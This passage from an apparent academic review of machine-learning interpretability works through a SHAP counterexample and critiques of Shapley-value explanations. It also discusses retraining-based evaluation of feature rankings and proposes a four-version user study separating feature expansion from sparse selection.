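The prediction to explain is the last row. Setting $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only $x_1$ is known and 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{x_1} &= \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0,\\
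\phi_{x_2} &= \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25 .
\end{aligned}$$

SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant input.

These values correctly divide up the difference between the prediction and the average, which is what SHAP is designed to do. Someone who knew only that $x_2 = 1$ would have good reason to expect a higher output than usual, so SHAP assigns part of the difference to $x_2$. But a reader should not use the chart to decide which input to change, because only a change in $x_1$ can alter this prediction, and the bar for $x_1$ is zero.

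It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva first found evidence by listing every possible function of a few variables, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges does not scale. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that the problem affects a much larger share of Boolean classifiers than the earlier work had found. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that suitable Boolean functions exist for every even number of variables from four upwards. But neither a proof that such functions exist nor a count that weights every possible function equally shows how common they are among models fitted to data.

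The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Létoffé and colleagues' paper attribute the problem to defining $v(S)$ as the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, not to Shapley's formula. They propose basing $v$ on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. In the simplest version, $v(S)$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the example above, $x_1$ then has a Shapley value of 1 and $x_2$ has a value of 0.

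This remedy suits classifiers better than regression models such as Wei's. When the output is a continuous number, the analyst has to choose a tolerance $\delta$ within which two predictions count as the same. For the function $f$ above, fixing $x_2$ at 0.5 keeps the output within 0.293 of its current value. If $\delta$ is smaller than that, only the two inputs together guarantee the prediction, and each gets a score of 0.5. If $\delta$ is slightly larger, $x_2$ is enough by itself and gets all the credit. The ranking therefore depends on $\delta$, which the data do not determine.

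Feature expansion doesn't remove the difficulty either. The function in the table equals $-0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. In the last row, the rule for linear models gives 0.75 to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and −1.5 to the product, so the irrelevant input $x_2$ still has a longer bar than the relevant input $x_1$. A reader needs the equation as well as the bars to see that the two terms containing $x_2$ cancel whenever $x_1 = 1$.

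### Accuracy after retraining

Another approach is to judge an explanation by whether its top features are useful. Rayegan and Menzies proposed this because user studies are hard to repeat across many tasks. They ranked the features of 60 data sets with EZR, SHAP and two standard selection methods, ReliefF and ANOVA. They then trained a new gradient-boosted tree model on the top features from each ranking. A ranking scores higher when the best setting its model finds is closer to the ideal.

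| Data set | Features kept | All features | SHAP | EZR | ReliefF | ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-D | 3 of 3 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| SS-N | 8 of 17 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| SS-V | 4 of 16 | 96 | 95 | 63 | 94 | 57 |
| SS-W | 7 of 16 | 99 | 74 | 59 | 74 | 74 |
| FFM-1000 | 7 of 1,044 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 71 |

This test can expose a bad selection. On SS-V, EZR and ANOVA clearly left out something important that SHAP and ReliefF kept. On FFM-1000, seven of more than a thousand features carried most of the useful information. EZR also had less data, since it used at most 150 labelled examples to rank the features.

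But the test often cannot distinguish between the methods. All five columns are identical for 18 of the 60 data sets, and in six of those 18 the selection removed no features.

The link between accuracy and faithfulness is also weaker than Rayegan and Menzies suggest when they argue that a faithful explanation should pick features that help another model. A model can rely on one of two near-identical inputs while an explanation credits the other, and a new model trained on the credited input would still predict well. A faithful explanation of a poor model may also select poor features. Retraining therefore measures whether the selected features are relevant to the output, which is only indirect evidence about what the original model used.

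Retraining also uses only the list of top features, not the direction or length of the bars that a reader sees. Reversing every sign in a correct explanation would leave the selected features and the score unchanged, even though the direction of every effect would then be wrong. Rayegan and Menzies assessed clarity separately, in a comparison they call subjective, by answering typical users' questions themselves rather than recruiting users.

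### A fair test

A fair test would separate the effects of the two steps and measure understanding directly. It would need four versions of the model, all with the same type of network and tuned with equal effort.

| Version | Inputs to the network in Wei's second experiment |
|---|---|
| Neither step | All 21 original inputs |
| Expansion only | All 2,024 terms |
| Selection only | A few original inputs |
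| Both steps | A few terms |

Comparing the last two versions shows what expansion adds when the model is already small, and comparing the second with the last shows what selection adds when the library is already large. If the two steps help only in combination, the gain from doing both will exceed the sum of the gains from doing each alone.

The four models should also be about equally accurate. Otherwise, a method could score well with readers by discarding real effects, since a model that always predicts the average is very easy to simulate. One solution is to train models of several sizes for each version and use the smallest whose error on separate data is within an agreed margin of a common target. With only 100 training samples, a network with 2,024 inputs would probably miss the target, so the test needs more data than Wei used. If a version still misses the target with more data,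 that is worth reporting.

Researchers also need to fit each version to many samples of the data, since Murdoch and colleagues regard stability as a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretation. A simple measure of stability is the number of features that two fits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of six terms with four in common have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5. Researchers should calculate the overlap for both terms and original inputs, because one fit may select $x_8$ and another $x_8^3$, which are different terms built from the same input. Stability selection could help choose the final lists, although a false term can also be stable. If the features come from inside a trained network, a version with random weights would be a useful control.

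Finally, participants would see explanations from several of these fits and take a prediction test like the one proposed earlier for SAFE-IML. In all four versions, the questions must be about the original inputs, because those are what a user measures. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even where the model is wrong. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, so the participants should resemble the model's intended users.

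The earlier estimate of about 420 people per group, based on the small difference in the bird study, was for comparing two groups. With four groups, about 210 people in each would be enough to detect an effect of that size from expansion, averaged over models with and without selection, because everyone contributes to the estimate. Detecting an extra gain of the same size from combining the two steps, beyond the sum of their separate effects, would require about 840 people per group.

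Published studies have run parts of this design.

| Study | Neither | Expansion only | Selection only | Both | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seber and Braatz | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cherepanova and colleagues | With noise | Yes | With noise | Yes | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
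| Dubey and colleagues (bird study) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Seber and Braatz used different kinds of model in different columns, so their comparisons do not separate the effect of feature expansion from that of sparse selection. Cherepanova and colleagues come closest to the full design when measuring accuracy, but their data without product features contained random features.

Wei could add the two missing versions to the second experiment with little extra work, because the data come from a known equation and the network already exists. Recruiting readers would take the most work.
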